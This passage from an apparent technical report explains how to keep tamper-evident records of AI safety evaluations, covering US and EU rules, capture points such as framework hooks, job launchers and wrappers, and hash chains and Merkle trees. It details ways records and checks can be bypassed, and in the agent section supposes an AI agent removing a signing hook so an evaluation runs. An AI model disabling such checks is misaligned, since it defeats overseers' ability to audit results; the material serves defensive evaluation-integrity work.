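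PROV would help if auditors had to read records from several developers, because the records would share a basic structure. But it doesn't specify which fields a safety evaluation needs, and an unsigned PROV file is as easy to edit as any other text file. A team just starting out could reasonably use a plain list of fields and convert copies to PROV later. It should keep the signed originals unchanged, because converting a record changes its bytes and therefore its hash.

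### What the rules require

Neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor the state laws in California and New York require developers to sign their evaluation records. They also differ in how much detail a developer has to keep and for how long.

| Rule | What developers must provide or keep about evaluations | How long they must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | A detailed description of the evaluations and their results, for regulators on request | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market |
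| California's SB 53 | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results | 5 years, but only for information removed from published documents |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 version | Tests and results, in enough detail for others to repeat the testing | As long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results | 5 years, but only for information removed from published documents |

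#### The EU code of practice

The EU code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers who don't sign it can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from August 2, 2026.

The code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also send the office a report on each model. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's major risks, and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests.

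In the invented example, this seems to cover the 44% as well as the 36%. "All results" is hard to read as meaning only the later attempt, though the developer might argue that it replaced the earlier one. It is less clear whether the two crashes are covered, since they produced no final result.

The report must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the developer picks the samples, the AI Office has to trust that they are random. With a signed list of 100 transcript hashes, the office could choose five entries itself and check that the files it received match those hashes.

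Under the code, evaluations should also be reproducible, meaning that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer would struggle to show this without most of the fields in the record above.

The code's Transparency chapter comes closest to requiring tamper-evident records. Signatories must protect their model documentation from unauthorized modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. That rule would cover changes by a hacker or a careless employee. It is less clear whether it covers edits a manager has approved, which a signed history would also expose. The documentation mostly describes the model and its training, so the rule may not cover evaluation records at all.

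#### California

SB 53 applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. Before or when they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must keep the removed information for five years.

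This retention rule applies only to information that the developer put in a document and then removed from the public version. If a developer writes only a short summary without test details, the rule does not require it to keep those details.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A court would have to decide whether publishing 36% and leaving out 44% is misleading. Good records could help an honest developer show that it had a sound reason for choosing the last score. They could also help prove a case against a dishonest developer, which gives some companies a reason to keep fewer records.

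*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. Checking those claims will be difficult if companies don't have to keep the details of their tests.

#### New York

New York originally required more. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to record their specific tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep this information while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. The duty applied only "as and when reasonably possible", but it would have covered most of the fields in the record of attempt 5.

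The amendment removed the duty to keep replicable test details. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the whole earlier article. Its only retention period is five years for redacted information, the same as California's. Lawmakers also dropped a duty to keep every version of the company's safety protocol, with the dates of any changes, which would have helped an auditor see whether a threshold had moved.

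Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact". That is a fair description of what companies must publish, but it understates how much the amendments change things for anyone who wants to check a published result.

The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. On November 17, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services can consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it might restore some of the lost detail without a new law.

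Another route is through the amended act, which requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The penalty for failing to comply is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a company promised in its framework to keep a signed record of every gating evaluation, the attorney general could presumably sue it for not doing so, though that threat may also persuade companies to promise less.

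#### Illinois and the choice of a retention period

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor gets access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). But the retention rule that Levi and colleagues describe covers the audit report, which the developer must keep for the life of the model plus five years. An auditor can't review transcripts that the developer deleted before the audit began.

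For a developer that has signed the EU code, a sensible minimum is to keep evaluation records for ten years after release. Gating evaluations happen before release, so their records may be kept for more than ten years. A company that expects to offer a model for longer than five years could also adopt New York's abandoned rule and keep the records until five years after it withdraws the model. Existing logs, such as Databricks's own copy of the audit log, are kept for much less time than either period.

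The EU's ten-year retention period starts when a model goes on the market, so Measure 10.1 sets no end date, and arguably no period at all, for a model that the company uses only internally. California and New York require large developers to send the state summaries of any risk assessments that concern internal use, normally every three months. The developer should set its own retention period for the records behind those summaries and put it in the signed plan before the first attempt.

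## Choosing where in the pipeline to capture the record

Once a team has agreed which fields to sign, it has to decide which software collects them. In the invented example, suppose the last line of the evaluation script signs the result. Attempts 1, 3 and 6 never reached that line, so only four of the seven attempts would leave a record. If the company's job system made the records instead, all seven could have one.

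Software developers face a similar choice when they record how they built a program. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a security framework that ranks such records by how hard they are to forge. SLSA's *Build* describes a level 1 record as trivial to bypass or forge. At level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, so forging one takes a deliberate attack, which deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could get fired. At level 3, the platform also keeps the signing key away from user-written steps and prevents runs from influencing one another.

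The same test applies to evaluations. If the code that produces a score can also access the key that signs it, whoever writes that code can sign any score they like.

### A call in the researcher's script

The simplest option is a function call in the evaluation script, next to the calls that log parameters and metrics. The researcher passes in the fields, and the function signs them or sends them to a signing service. The ar-io plugin, covered in the next section, works this way.

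A call can record any information available to the script, including facts that are hard to infer from outside it, such as which plan an attempt belongs to. It also works with any evaluation framework, or with none. But somebody has to edit every script to add the call, and anyone who can edit a script can delete it. Like a tracker, the call also can't check the score it receives.

Two calls work better than one. If the script signs an opening record before the first task, a crash leaves that record without a matching end record, and an auditor can ask what happened. That would account for attempts 1, 3 and 6. A researcher could still switch off both calls for a "test" and switch them back on once the scores look good.

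### A hook in the evaluation framework

With a hook, the framework rather than the script calls the logging code. According to UK AISI's *Hooks*, Inspect can run a hook at more than a dozen kinds of event, from the start of a set of evaluations to a single model call.

Some of these events solve the counting problems described earlier. Inspect fires an event at the start and end of every attempt at a sample, including retries. The end event contains the error and whether Inspect will try again. Inspect fires another event when it reuses an answer from the cache. The hooks documented by inspect-mlflow don't use either kind of event, but a signing hook could use them to fill in the record's count of task retries. The event that ends a run contains any error that stopped it, so the hook could record many crashes too. If the machine fails, Inspect can't fire that event, and only a record made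 at the start will survive.

Researchers can use a hook by installing a package, without changing their scripts. But whoever controls the evaluation's environment can switch the hook off. Many hooks, including inspect-mlflow's, depend on an environment variable, so removing that variable may be enough to disable them. An administrator can set another variable, `INSPECT_REQUIRED_HOOKS`, to make Inspect stop at startup if a listed hook isn't installed. This catches a researcher who forgot to install the package, but a researcher using their own machine can remove that variable too. A hook that is installed but inactive might also pass the check.

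Inspect's hooks fail open, so a run continues even if the hook can't record it. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.hooks* explains that Inspect catches a hook's errors and logs a warning so that they don't affect the evaluation. If the signing service is down for an afternoon, every evaluation during that time can finish with a score but no signed record. The only error Inspect doesn't catch is one that signals that the run has hit a limit. An engineer could use that error to stop unrecorded runs, but the log might then attribute the stop to a limit that nobody had set.

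Hooks also run in the same process as the evaluation code, which could therefore read any private key a hook holds. Moving the key to a separate signing service helps, but the evaluation code could still use the hook's credentials to send the service a false record.

Other hooks can also make the record inaccurate, because Inspect lets a hook change the messages, tools and settings just before each model call. If the signing hook copies the system prompt when the task starts and another hook later shortens it, the record will contain a prompt that the model never received. The signing hook should therefore take the messages, tools and settings from the completed model calls.

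### A gateway in front of the tracking server

Many teams already have software in the right place for a gateway. MLflow recommends that production teams use a VPN or a reverse proxy to add encryption and logins to the tracking server. A reverse proxy receives requests and forwards them to the server, so an engineer could extend it to sign a copy of each one.

A gateway can also capture what people do after a run has ended. If somebody logs 0.97 to a March run in April and backdates it to March, the gateway's copy will show that the request arrived in April. It can record deletions too. A hook or a script call can't capture these later changes because it stops when the evaluation stops.

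The evaluation code doesn't have to change, but the client library has to send its data to the gateway's address. MLflow takes that address from an environment variable or a function call, so a researcher can bypass the gateway by changing the address to a database on their laptop. The team should block direct connections to the tracking server, or people can keep using the server's old address.

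By default, the MLflow server passes files on to storage, so transcripts travel through the gateway and it can capture them. If an administrator has turned this off, researchers' machines upload files directly to storage, and the gateway receives only a request for the storage address, so it can't hash the transcripts. Experiments created while uploads were direct keep their storage location even after the administrator changes the setting, so the team has to create new experiments. Some teams run a second server just for files, and that server needs a gateway too.

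A gateway misses attempts that crash before they contact the tracker, as well as any edits made directly in the database.

### A wrapper around the process

A wrapper starts the evaluation command and monitors it from outside. Supercomputing centres already use a similar method to track which programs people run. Their tool, XALT, records each program's name, the software it depends on, how many machines it uses and how long it runs, according to the Texas Advanced Computing Center's *XALT*.

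XALT runs its own code before and after the main part of each program. It could track every program on a cluster, but sites have to filter what it collects to keep the amount of data manageable. This shows that a company could apply a wrapper to every program by default, without relying on researchers to remember.

XALT's limits also matter for evaluations. According to ALCF, a supercomputing facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, XALT writes one record when a program starts and another when it ends, but no end record if the program exits abnormally. A start record without an end record therefore suggests a crash, but the reason isn't recorded. For jobs that use MPI, a standard way to split work across many processes, XALT makes run records for only one process.

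### K-Veritas

In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) present K-Veritas, a wrapper that also produces a signed record. They want researchers to be unable to alter or deny what their computations produced, and argue that conferences should require proof of this with every paper that reports experiments.

A researcher puts a few words in front of the usual command:

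```
kveritas run --seal -- python train.py
```

K-Veritas then starts the script and captures everything it prints. It extracts metrics from that text and hashes the source files before and after the run. In the background, it samples processor, memory and disk use. At the end, it computes one SHA-256 digest covering the whole session and sends only the digest to a separate signing service. The service returns a signature, and the researcher gets a signed PDF report and an archive of the source code. Anyone can check the report without an account.

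Keita and Homan set out six properties that any such system must have:

- The observer must not change the computation.
- It must never access the dataset, though it may record the dataset's size.
- The record must tie the reported numbers to a particular execution, with hardware activity that fits the claim.
- Any change to the record must be detectable.
- The researcher must not hold the signing key.
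- Anyone must be able to check the record without trusting the researcher.

They also put the guarantee in mathematical form. Let R be the record of what the observer witnessed, and let R* and σ* be the record and signature that a cheater presents. Then:

```
Pr[ Verify(R*, σ*) = 1 and R* ≠ R ] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash
```

The two terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero, so a cheater can't make a different record pass the check without breaking the cryptography. But if somebody deceives the observer, R itself is false and still passes the check.

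The signing service receives only a digest, which protects the researcher's data but means the service can't distinguish a real session from an invented one. It has to rely on the observer program, which runs on the researcher's machine. A researcher who managed to pass off an altered observer as the real one could get invented numbers signed.

#### The published records

Keita and Homan's main example is a record of an independent reproduction of llama2.c, a small open-source project. On October 8, 2026, a researcher trained a 15-million-parameter language model on a collection of children's stories. The run took 2 hours and 23 minutes on one graphics card and ended with a validation loss (a measure of prediction error) of 1.1907. K-Veritas tracked 66 files, none of which had changed by the end of the run. The researcher withheld 50 data files from the published archive, but the record contains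 their hashes.

The record also has a "coherence" score of 0.50, which K-Veritas labels as coherent. The score measures whether readings such as processor and memory use rise and fall together, as they would in a single computation. K-Veritas took 7,200 samples during this run. At the rate of one sample per second that Keita and Homan describe, those samples would cover exactly two hours and leave 23 minutes unaccounted for, a gap an auditor would want explained.

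Two other records show what the hardware readings can add for evaluations. In one, a researcher tested the Mamba-370M model on a local graphics card for about five minutes, and K-Veritas collected 3,136 samples. In the other, the evaluation lasted 1.8 seconds. K-Veritas collected eight samples, registered no processor time and reported having too little data to judge coherence. The second record's signature still ties the numbers to the code that printed them, but nothing shows that real computation took place.

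Safety evaluations of large models could have the same problem even when they run for hours. The evaluation script often sends its questions over a network to a model on other machines, and a wrapper around the script can't measure the graphics processors there. The company would have to wrap the model server as well.

#### Counting attempts, and the attacks that remain

K-Veritas registers every run made under it with the signing service when the run ends, even if the run failed or was interrupted. The sealed record then includes the number of runs and how many the researcher kept. In the invented example, a report on attempt 7 could list seven runs, two of them failed and one interrupted, and a reader would know to ask about the other scores. An auditor should check what the count covers, because a count that restarted with every new session would always be one. All three records described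 above list a single run.

Keita and Homan are open about the attacks that K-Veritas doesn't stop:

- A researcher can make runs outside the wrapper.
- A script can do heavy computation and then print numbers that the researcher chose in advance.
- An altered operating system can feed the observer false readings.
- A virtual machine or altered firmware can misreport the hardware.
- Someone who steals the service's signing key can sign anything.

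The K-Veritas paper argues that the system still makes cheating harder, because a cheat who once needed only a text editor now has to run real computation or tamper with the operating system. This argument is good when applied to academic papers but weaker for an AI company, whose engineers administer their own machines and have computing power to spare.

The system is also new. Its public registry held 43 records when Keita and Homan wrote about it, and their examples are far smaller than a frontier company's evaluations.

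### The job launcher

Companies usually run large evaluations on a shared cluster, where a job launcher assigns machines and starts the code. The launcher can make a record before any of the researcher's code runs.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has built Hawk, a launcher for Inspect. A researcher submits a file that lists the tasks, agents and models. According to METR's *Architecture*, a central server then checks the researcher's login and the file, and creates a separate job on Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across many machines. The job installs the evaluation code, runs Inspect and writes the logs to cloud storage. The job gets short-lived credentials that work only for its own folder, so code in one evaluation can't use them to overwrite another evaluation's logs.

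This setup provides several fields that a script would otherwise have to report about itself. The server records who submitted the job and when, and the submitted file can pin the evaluation code to an exact commit. If a job ends without finishing its logs, Hawk closes them. It marks the evaluation as cancelled if somebody deleted the job, and as an error otherwise. Attempts 1, 3 and 6 would therefore remain in the history. While an evaluation is running, Hawk can also copy partial results to a database within about a minute, though this feature is off by default. With it on, an auditor could see how attempt 6 was going before it crashed.

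Hawk normally sends model calls through a proxy that checks the credentials on each request and forwards the request to the right provider, according to METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*. METR logs these requests, so it has a second record of what the evaluation did. But a researcher can configure a run to use their own provider keys and skip the proxy.

A launcher can record little of what happens inside the code it runs. METR's *Running Evaluations* warns that Hawk can't detect models hidden in a task's arguments, such as a second model that grades the answers, so researchers have to declare them. Hawk has a restricted mode in which a run using Hawk's credentials can call only declared models, so calls to an undeclared grader would fail. This makes the declaration much stronger evidence of which models the run used, and other launchers could add a similar mode.

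Researchers can't switch off a launcher for jobs that go through it, but they may be able to run jobs without it. METR's *Inspect Hawk* describes a local mode that runs the same file on a researcher's own machine, and plain Inspect works without Hawk.

METR's architecture includes tools that edit results after a run, to redact or correct them, and an optional tool that deletes a job's files and database entries. METR keeps an audit trail of edits, but the architecture has no step for signing logs. A company that wanted signed records would have to sign each log before anyone could use these tools.

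Tekton Chains is an existing launcher-level signing tool for software builds. Red Hat's *Using Tekton Chains for OpenShift Pipelines supply chain security* explains that Chains observes every task run on a cluster by default. When a task finishes, Chains takes a snapshot of the run, converts the snapshot to a standard format, and signs and stores it. Task authors don't have to call Chains.

### Atlas and the companion container

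A companion container, or "sidecar", is a separate program that the platform starts alongside each job. It can monitor a job more closely than a launcher can, while staying outside the researcher's code.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, uses this design. Its prototype attaches a sidecar to Kubeflow, an open-source system for running machine-learning pipelines on Kubernetes. The sidecar hashes every dataset and model that enters or leaves a step and records what the step did. It then signs a statement about the step that includes the hashes of the statements for the step's inputs. An auditor can follow these hashes back from a finished model to its original data.

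Atlas stores the statements in a modified version of Rekor, an open-source append-only log. The modified log checks the signatures before accepting an entry. Atlas also runs the pipeline inside trusted hardware, a protected part of the processor that can prove which software it loaded. Extending this proof to graphics processors remains difficult.

To verify a model, Atlas first checks who signed the statements and whether the model's hash matches the expected one. It then checks that each step ran as expected, and finally traces the model's history as far back as the auditor's policy requires.

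Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two pipelines. In one, they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, and followed it to deployment. In the other, they fine-tuned a BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance, using base models with about two billion parameters. They report that Atlas added less than 8% to training time in all their tests, mostly from generating the records. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half compared with their unoptimized version.

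These results are encouraging, but Spoczynski and colleagues call the tests preliminary and leave fuller benchmarks to future work. They give percentages rather than running times, so a reader can't tell how long verification takes. They also found that verification time grows in proportion to the model's size, so a model with a trillion parameters could take about 500 times as long as one with two billion.

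Neither pipeline was a safety evaluation. If the 8% figure still applied, it would add about half an hour to attempt 5, which ran for 6 hours and 46 minutes. A company could reduce the delay by applying full checks only to gating evaluations, much as Spoczynski and colleagues suggest concentrating checks on critical stages.

Researchers don't have to rewrite their training code to use Atlas, but the company needs a platform that can attach the sidecar. Attaching it is harder on older supercomputers, whose job schedulers often provide too little detail about what a job is doing. The company also has to decide who runs the log. Atlas assumes that the log's operator is trustworthy, but an outside auditor may not accept that if the developer runs the log.

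### When AI agents launch the runs

AI agents already help people run evaluations. UK AISI points users to a plugin that teaches coding agents to monitor running Inspect evaluations and analyze the results. In the invented example, an agent called eval-runner-2 started attempt 5.

The easiest way to get records from an agent is to put "sign a record of every evaluation" in its instructions. The agent may usually comply, but nothing forces it to. If the signing hook causes an error and a researcher asks the agent to get the evaluation working, the agent might remove the hook without intending to hide a result. Keita and Homan conclude that an instruction like this "does not qualify" as a complete record, because a bug or a compromised operator could let an action go unrecorded.

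A stronger method captures the record at the tool boundary, the point where an agent's request to run a command or change a file passes to the software that carries it out. K-Veritas has a mode for agents that places a hook there. The hook commits an entry to the log before the action takes effect, so an agent can't skip the entry by forgetting it.

OpenAgentLock's *Hook → daemon path* describes the same order of events in another tool. Before an agent's tool call runs, a control program checks it against a policy, adds an entry to a ledger, and then returns a decision to allow or deny the call. Inspect, by contrast, passes a tool call's event to its hooks only when the call is complete. If the process dies halfway through a dangerous command, the hook may never receive the event.

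Keita and Homan's definition starts with a rule, D, that fixes in advance which actions the log must include, such as tool calls, file changes and the creation of sub-agents. Each entry names the agent that acted and contains hashes of the action's inputs and outputs. K-Veritas links each entry to the one before it by hash, as in the append-only log described earlier, and the signing service signs the start of the chain, including D, and the last link. A checker can then find the first entry that somebody has changed, moved or assigned to a different agent. Entries for sub-agents also name the main agent above them, so an auditor can reconstruct which agent started which. An entry made before an action can't contain the action's result, so the system also has to record the output once the tool returns.

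The guarantee is only as broad as D. If D covers only tool calls and an agent runs `python run_all.py`, which launches 50 evaluations, the log will contain one action. To count the evaluations, the team needs a launcher or wrapper. The team should also give the agent its own login to the launcher, so that the "responsible" field comes from the login rather than from what the agent says about itself.

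Even a complete log, like any signed record, doesn't show that the agent ran the evaluation properly. A draft standard published through the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, states this limit.

### Comparing the five capture points

| Capture point | What it can record | Who can switch it off | What has to change | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call in the script | Anything the script passes to it | Anyone who can edit the script | Every evaluation script | Crashes before the call, and false values |
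| Framework hook | Tasks, samples, retries, model calls and errors | Anyone who controls the evaluation's environment | The installed packages and settings | Other frameworks, and runs during a hook failure |
| Gateway | Everything sent to the tracker, including later edits and deletions | Anyone who can change the tracking address, and the gateway's administrators | Server addresses and network rules | Unlogged attempts, direct file uploads and database edits |
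| Process wrapper | The command, code, printed output and local hardware use | Whoever types the command, unless the site applies the wrapper by default | The command | Work on other machines, and details the script doesn't print |
| Job launcher or companion container | Who started the job, its settings, its start and end, and the files a companion container hashes | The platform's administrators | How researchers submit jobs, and the platform itself | Local runs, and choices hidden in the code |

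For gating evaluations, a company with a shared cluster should capture the record at the launcher and add a framework hook. The launcher can record that an attempt took place even if the hook failed, and the hook can add the retries and transcripts that the launcher doesn't collect. The platform should hold the signing key and keep it away from both the researcher's code and the hook.

A wrapper is a better fit for a small team or an outside evaluator without a cluster, because it takes one extra command and works with any framework. A gateway is best for a team that already relies on MLflow and worries about records being edited later, and it can be combined with any of the other methods. A script call is useful for trying out the record's fields before building anything larger, and for unusual evaluations that no hook supports.

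All five miss runs made entirely outside them, and none is safe from tampering by the company's platform administrators, who can alter a launcher as easily as a researcher can edit a script. A copy of each record, or at least its hash, therefore has to leave the administrators' control soon after capture.

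## Signing records and keeping a history that cannot be quietly rewritten

In attempt 5 of the invented example, the model solved 44 of 100 hacking tasks, above the 40% danger threshold. The developer published a later score of 36%, so anyone who wants that figure to go unquestioned has a reason to edit or remove the record of attempt 5. The recording system can make such a change detectable by writing the record in a canonical form, hashing and signing it, linking it to the previous entry, and giving someone outside the company a hash of the whole history.

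### From a record to a signed envelope

Two programs can store the same record as different bytes. One might put the score before the attempt number, or write 44 as 44.0. The hashes would then differ, and an auditor could mistake the difference in format for tampering.

A canonical form prevents this by fixing one way to write each record. Many tools store records as JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, set out rules for doing this in JSON. A program removes the spaces between items, sorts the fields by name, writes each number in a standard way and encodes the text as UTF-8. Suppose a script produces these fields for attempt 5:

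```
{ "solved": 44.0, "counted": 100, "attempt": 5, "outcome": "finished" }
```

In canonical form, they become:

```
{"attempt":5,"counted":100,"outcome":"finished","solved":44}
```

Programs often use the value NaN, short for "not a number", for a missing score. JSON doesn't allow NaN, so software that follows the rules must stop with an error when it finds one. Attempts 1, 3 and 6 have no final score, so a recording system that used NaN for them would fail on exactly the attempts that crashed or that somebody stopped. It should write `null` instead.

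Random seeds are sometimes larger than about 9 quadrillion, and whole numbers that large can lose their last digits, so the team should store seeds as text. The rules also leave lists in their original order, so the list of 100 transcript hashes needs an agreed order, such as by task number.

The system then hashes the canonical bytes with SHA-256 and requests a signature from a signing service. The key should stay in that service, as it does in K-Veritas, so that the evaluation code can't read it.

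The signature has to stay with the record, so both go in a package called an envelope. A common format is the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* shows its three parts: the record encoded as plain characters, a label for the type of data, and one or more signatures. The signature also covers the label, so nobody can trick a program into reading the signed data as another kind of document.

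DSSE signs the exact bytes it receives, so an auditor can check an envelope without knowing anything about canonical forms. A canonical form is still useful because MLflow holds a second copy of the same facts. An auditor can rebuild the record from the values now in MLflow, hash it and compare the result with the hash of the signed version. Without an agreed form, the hashes could differ even if nobody had changed anything.

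### Linking the entries

A signature protects one record but doesn't reveal whether another is missing. To protect the whole history, the system computes a new hash each time it adds an entry:

```
h(i) = H( h(i-1) || record(i) )
```

Here H is SHA-256, the two bars mean "joined end to end", and h(0) is a string of zeros. The plan is record 1, so attempt 5 is record 6, and h(6) is computed from that record and h(5). The signing service also signs the latest hash after each new record. By November 12, the latest hash is h(8), which depends on the plan and all seven attempts.

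*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) uses the same formula for AI systems in areas such as clinical trials. Kao proves that anyone who produced two different histories with the same final hash would also have found two different inputs that H maps to the same hash. As far as is publicly known, nobody can do that for SHA-256. AI companies have recently made discoveries in cryptography, so a team should store the hash method's name in each entry. The team can then move the log to a new method while the old one is still sound.

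Suppose a database administrator changes the 44 in attempt 5 to 34. The record no longer matches its signature, and recomputing h(6) from it gives a different value from the stored one. The administrator can replace h(6), h(7) and h(8) with recomputed values, but can't sign the new record or the new final hash without the key.

If the administrator removes attempt 5, every remaining record still has a valid signature. But the attempt numbers jump from 4 to 6, and the stored h(7) doesn't match the value computed from h(5) and the record of attempt 6.

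Cutting off the end of the log is harder to detect. On the evening of November 11, the administrator could delete attempts 5 and 6 and restore h(5), which the service had signed the day before. The remaining entries would still pass their checks. The signing service should therefore store the latest hash it signed and reject requests to continue from an older one.

None of this stops somebody who controls both the log and the signing key from changing a record. That person can write 34 in the record, sign it again, recompute three hashes and sign the last hash. The new log is as consistent as the old one, so an auditor who sees only the new version can't detect the change.

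### Anchoring the latest hash

The rewritten log has a different final hash, so the change is detectable if an outsider, such as an auditor, a regulator or a public log, holds the original h(8). A copy of h(6) or h(7) would also work, but h(5) wouldn't, because the team computed it before attempt 5. A hash is 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the scores, so emailing it to an auditor would be enough to start with.

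People can rewrite a record until it is anchored. Attempt 5 ended at 15:47 UTC on November 11. If the system sends out its latest hash once a day at midnight, someone has more than eight hours to change 44 to 34. Kao recommends anchoring every event separately when the stakes are high and grouping routine ones, and estimates that grouping cuts anchoring costs by a factor of 10 to 100. Companies run few enough gating evaluations that they can anchor each record as soon as they sign it.

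An outsider who starts checking a log late gets much less protection. Oversight's *Replacing the Custom Merkle Log with Sigstore Rekor v2* explains why a small project stopped relying on its own log. The log worked, but the developer writes that "nobody trusts my log server", and a new auditor has no earlier hash to compare with the current one. The auditors that AI companies hire under the White House accord will be in the same position unless the companies deposited hashes with a third party beforehand.

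Anchoring also can't recover deleted records. If the developer destroys the whole log, the auditor's 64-character hash shows that a history existed but not what was in it.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

Checking a single record in a chain also requires the records that follow it. To confirm that attempt 5 belongs to the history, an auditor who trusts h(8) needs h(5), the record of attempt 5 and both later records. In a log of a million entries, the auditor could have to read hundreds of thousands of records about other evaluations.

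A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The system hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash, called the root, is left. With P for the plan and A1 to A7 for the attempts, the tree looks like this:

```
                     root
            /                  \
         P-A3                 A4-A7
        /     \              /     \
     P-A1    A2-A3        A4-A5   A6-A7
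     /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
    P   A1  A2  A3       A4  A5  A6  A7
```

To prove that attempt 5 is in the log, the developer gives the auditor its record and three hashes: A4, A6-A7 and P-A3. The auditor then works up the tree:

1. Hash the record to get A5.
2. Combine A4 with A5 to get A4-A5.
3. Combine that with A6-A7 to get A4-A7.
4. Combine P-A3 with that to get the root, and compare it with the anchored root.

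The auditor never sees the other records. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define this kind of tree precisely. They designed it for logging the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, but they note that it could hold any data. Their definition adds one byte before hashing, 0 for a record and 1 for a pair:

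```
record:  H( 0x00 || record )
pair:    H( 0x01 || left || right )
```

Without the extra byte, somebody could take the two hashes that make up a pair and present them as if they were a record.

A second kind of proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor received the root on the evening of November 11, when the log held the plan and six attempts. After attempt 7, the developer sends the four hashes A6, A7, A4-A5 and P-A3. The auditor can rebuild the old root from A6, A4-A5 and P-A3, and the new root from all four. If both match, nobody has changed or removed any of the first seven entries. If somebody had edited attempt 5 in between, A4-A5 would be different, and no set of four hashes would produce both roots.

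A proof of inclusion can't show that a list is complete. The published attempt 7 would pass its check even if no one mentioned attempt 5, so an auditor has to ask for every entry under the plan.

The operator of a log could also keep two versions, one with the 44% for a regulator and one without it for customers. Each version would pass every check on its own. Laurie and colleagues warn about this and conclude that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. Outsiders can detect the deception by comparing the roots they have received. Independent "witnesses" can also guard against it by signing each new root only after checking that existing entries are unchanged and new ones have only been added at the end.

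For a team with eight entries, a chain with an anchored final hash gives the same protection as a tree, and an auditor can read the whole log in an afternoon. Trees become useful once a log covers many evaluations and each outsider should see only some of them.

### How the ar-io plugin does it

The ar-io plugin adds many of these steps to MLflow. Its developer, kemp, calls it an early version in *I built ar-io-mlflow*, and the documentation labels it alpha. It is a useful example because its cryptography is sound but its default settings let people bypass it in several ways.

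A researcher calls `ario_mlflow.anchor()` near the end of an MLflow run, after logging the results. According to *ar.io MLflow plugin*, the plugin hashes the run's files and writes a record of its parameters, metrics and file hashes in the JCS canonical form. It then builds and signs a small envelope containing the record's SHA-256 hash, the hash of the previous record and a public key.

The envelope is about 500 bytes long and goes to Arweave, a public network for permanent storage. The record itself stays in MLflow as a file called `payload.json`. The public can see that somebody anchored something, but cannot see the scores. *Verifiable AI with ar.io* describes MLflow as the system of record and Arweave as a witness.

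To check a run later, the plugin does the following:

- It fetches the envelope from Arweave.
- It hashes `payload.json` and compares the result with the hash in the envelope.
- It rebuilds the record from the run's current values in MLflow and compares that with `payload.json`.
- It checks the envelope's signature.

These checks catch a direct database edit, which leaves no trace in MLflow's own history. If an administrator changes 44 to 34 in the database, the rebuilt record won't match `payload.json`. If the administrator also changes that file, the file won't match the envelope on Arweave. Auditors can run the same checks without the plugin, using any software that supports JCS, SHA-256 and the signature method.

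An outside company can check the public half. *Operator Attestations* describes a service for the operators of gateways, the servers that give access to Arweave. The service confirms that an envelope exists, downloads it, hashes it and verifies the signature on the upload. The operator can then sign the result. But the service uses only data from Arweave, so it can't check whether the record in MLflow still matches.

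The plugin's defaults are weaker than the design. The script has to call the plugin, so attempts 1, 3 and 6 would have left no envelope. If nobody supplies a signing key, the plugin generates one and saves it in the researcher's home folder. The signature check then uses the public key inside the envelope, so somebody could generate a new key, sign a false record and pass the check. To catch this, an auditor needs to get the company's real public key some other way. A team can supply its own signing key through an environment variable, but the evaluation code can read that key too.

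A run succeeds even if the upload to Arweave fails, but the plugin marks it as "signed" rather than anchored. The only copy of the envelope is then on the company's own systems, where whoever holds the key could replace it. *Training Provenance* advises teams to watch for runs with this status and to back up their MLflow files separately, since the envelope is of little use without the record it refers to.

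The links between envelopes are also vulnerable, because the plugin finds the previous record's hash in an MLflow tag, which people can edit. If somebody reset the tag to attempt 4's hash before attempt 7 began, attempt 7 would link to attempt 4 and skip attempt 5. The envelope for attempt 5 would still be on Arweave, but an auditor who followed the links back from attempt 7 would miss it. Its Arweave address is in another tag on the run, so the auditor could lose the address too if somebody deleted the run. The team should send the auditor each address as soon as the plugin creates it.

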